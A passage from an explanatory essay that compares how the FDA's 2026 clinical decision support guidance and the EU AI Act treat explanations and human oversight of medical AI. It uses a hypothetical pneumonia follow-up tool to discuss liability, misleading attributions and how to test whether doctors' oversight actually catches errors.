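- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as diagnoses and laboratory results.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to them.
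- It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of these criteria remains a device, and its maker may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. All the chest X-ray models and skin-cancer classifiers fail the first criterion, however good their explanations are. A model like the one for pneumonia risk, which uses ordinary items from a patient's record, is more likely to meet the criteria.

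The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the criteria. The FDA revised it on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment, and corrected it slightly on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls the lack of prior comment unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation", but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that many existing policies remain.

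Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the current version, sets out what the FDA recommends for the fourth criterion. The software or its labelling should give:

- its purpose, the intended users and the intended patients
- the medical information it needs, why this is relevant, and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results
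- relevant details about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

Makers may take another approach if it also enables independent review. None of the four items tests whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. They state its purpose and overall performance, but not exactly which information it takes from the patient's record, how the cases vary by breast density or ethnicity, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. A doctor therefore can't tell whether the results apply to a particular patient or why the software recommended a scan.

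The FDA also regulates software as a medical device if it supports critical, time-sensitive decisions. The agency holds that a professional facing such a decision probably won't have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It adds that automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software did not prompt them, increases in urgent situations. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from ordinary records may be exempt, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is a device, as is a sepsis alarm.

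### One hospital product under both rules

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program called Lungplan. Before a doctor discharges a pneumonia patient, Lungplan takes the patient's age, diagnoses and latest laboratory results from the record and estimates the risk of death within 90 days. It then ranks three follow-up options: a phone call, a clinic visit and an appointment with a lung specialist. The screen also shows the five factors with the largest attributions. For one patient, it shows that a history of asthma lowered the estimate.

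In the United States, Lungplan could probably avoid regulation as a device because it uses no images or signals, offers several options and leaves the doctor time to think. In the EU, it would probably count as high-risk, because medical-device law usually requires an outside body to assess software that informs treatment. The doctor's involvement would not change this. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a condition for complying with the high-risk rules, not as grounds for exemption.

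| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Gives doctors enough information to review the basis for a recommendation | Designs the system so that doctors can interpret and override it, and supplies instructions |
| Hospital | Has no duty under the exemption | Assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Doctor | Is supposed to rely on their own judgement | Is supposed to interpret the output correctly and watch for over-reliance |
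| Patient | Gains no right to an explanation from the exemption | Has no right under Article 86, because follow-up planning is not in Annex III |

The company might sell the same model to emergency departments as an alarm that ranks arriving patients by their risk of dying within 24 hours. In the United States, the alarm would count as a device because the doctor has too little time to review its reasons. In the EU, Annex III includes emergency triage, so Articles 13 and 14 would probably apply from December 2027, and patients could ask for an explanation under Article 86. The hospital would also have to tell patients that it uses AI in the decision. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* includes this duty in its summary of the Act.

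### Who is responsible for a misreading

The doctor with the asthmatic patient may conclude from Lungplan's screen that asthma protects the patient, choose the phone call, and learn a week later that the patient died at home. The attribution is accurate, but it may reflect the extra care that asthmatic patients received, as in the 1990s pneumonia records.

Neither rule settles who must pay for the harm to the patient. Courts would decide that under malpractice and product-liability law, which varies from place to place. The two rules would probably influence the arguments in those cases.

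In the United States, the company could say that it had disclosed the basis for the recommendation and that the doctor was supposed to use their own judgement. The doctor could reply that an attribution with no warning about past treatment did not give them enough information to really review the recommendation. If the FDA agreed with the doctor, it could treat Lungplan as a device that the company had sold without the required clearance.

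In the EU, an authority could ask whether the company knew about the problem with asthma and left it out of the instructions, and whether the hospital had assigned a competent person. It could fine the company or the hospital for failing in its duties. A doctor employed by the hospital is normally neither a provider nor a deployer, so the doctor would not face these fines but might still face a malpractice claim.

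Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish a trustworthy system, which gives users good reasons to accept its output, from an accountable one, which lets people assign blame when the output is wrong. Lungplan's screen could help people assign blame without giving the doctor good reasons to accept its output. If a record showed that the doctor saw the asthma entry, the doctor would be easy to blame, even though the entry was misleading.

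They also ask whether a maker is at fault for choosing an unsuitable explanation method when the model itself works properly. It seems reasonable to hold the maker responsible, because even a careful doctor can't tell from the screen that an attribution is unfaithful.

### Testing whether oversight works

Both rules depend on people being able to use the right information when they receive it, but clinicians in the *JAMA* experiment often followed biased models even when they had heat maps. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how authorities might check compliance with Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight is effective. Lungplan could pass a checklist if it had an explanation screen, an override button and a warning about automation bias, but only a study would show whether doctors catch its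 mistakes.

Suppose doctors review 100 past cases, and Lungplan's advice is wrong in 20 of them. They correct 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations but also replace 4 of the 80 right ones with something worse. The number of wrong decisions is then

20 − 8 + 4 = 16

The doctors' oversight helps a little, but they still miss 12 of the program's mistakes. To find out what the explanations contribute, the company would need a second group of doctors who see the recommendations without the attributions. If that group also makes 16 wrong decisions, there is no sign that the explanations helped.

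Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance sets a pass mark for such a test. The FDA comes closest, saying that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether they meet the fourth criterion. Gyevnar and colleagues criticised the 2023 draft of the AI Act for lacking guidance on how to certify transparency, which could leave makers to regulate themselves.

The laws do include some measures to help people interpret output. The AI Act requires suitable interfaces and competent, trained overseers, and the FDA wants software to present the most important information first so that it doesn't overwhelm doctors. Such measures can work. In the loan study by Kaufman and colleagues, adding exact values to curves considerably improved people's understanding. A short training session on Lungplan could use the asthma entry to show that an attribution doesn't establish a cause. *Under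 the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* (McClune, 2026) argues that overseers need a real job and that the initial cost should be small compared with the later savings.

This is a good argument for training and better design, but the EU has recently weakened one of the relevant duties. Article 4 of the Act used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support it and need not guarantee a particular level for any individual. The EU justified the change partly by citing the burden on smaller companies. Making doctors aware of over-reliance may not be enough, since AI advice swayed even the sceptical experts in the experiments Ghassemi described.

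Training also doesn't remove the need for testing, because a hospital can find out whether the training worked only by giving doctors cases with known errors. Article 14 already ties oversight measures to the level of risk, so the testing need not be equally extensive for every product. A small study might be enough for Lungplan's follow-up advice, while the emergency alarm would justify a proper trial. The European standards still in preparation could require both.
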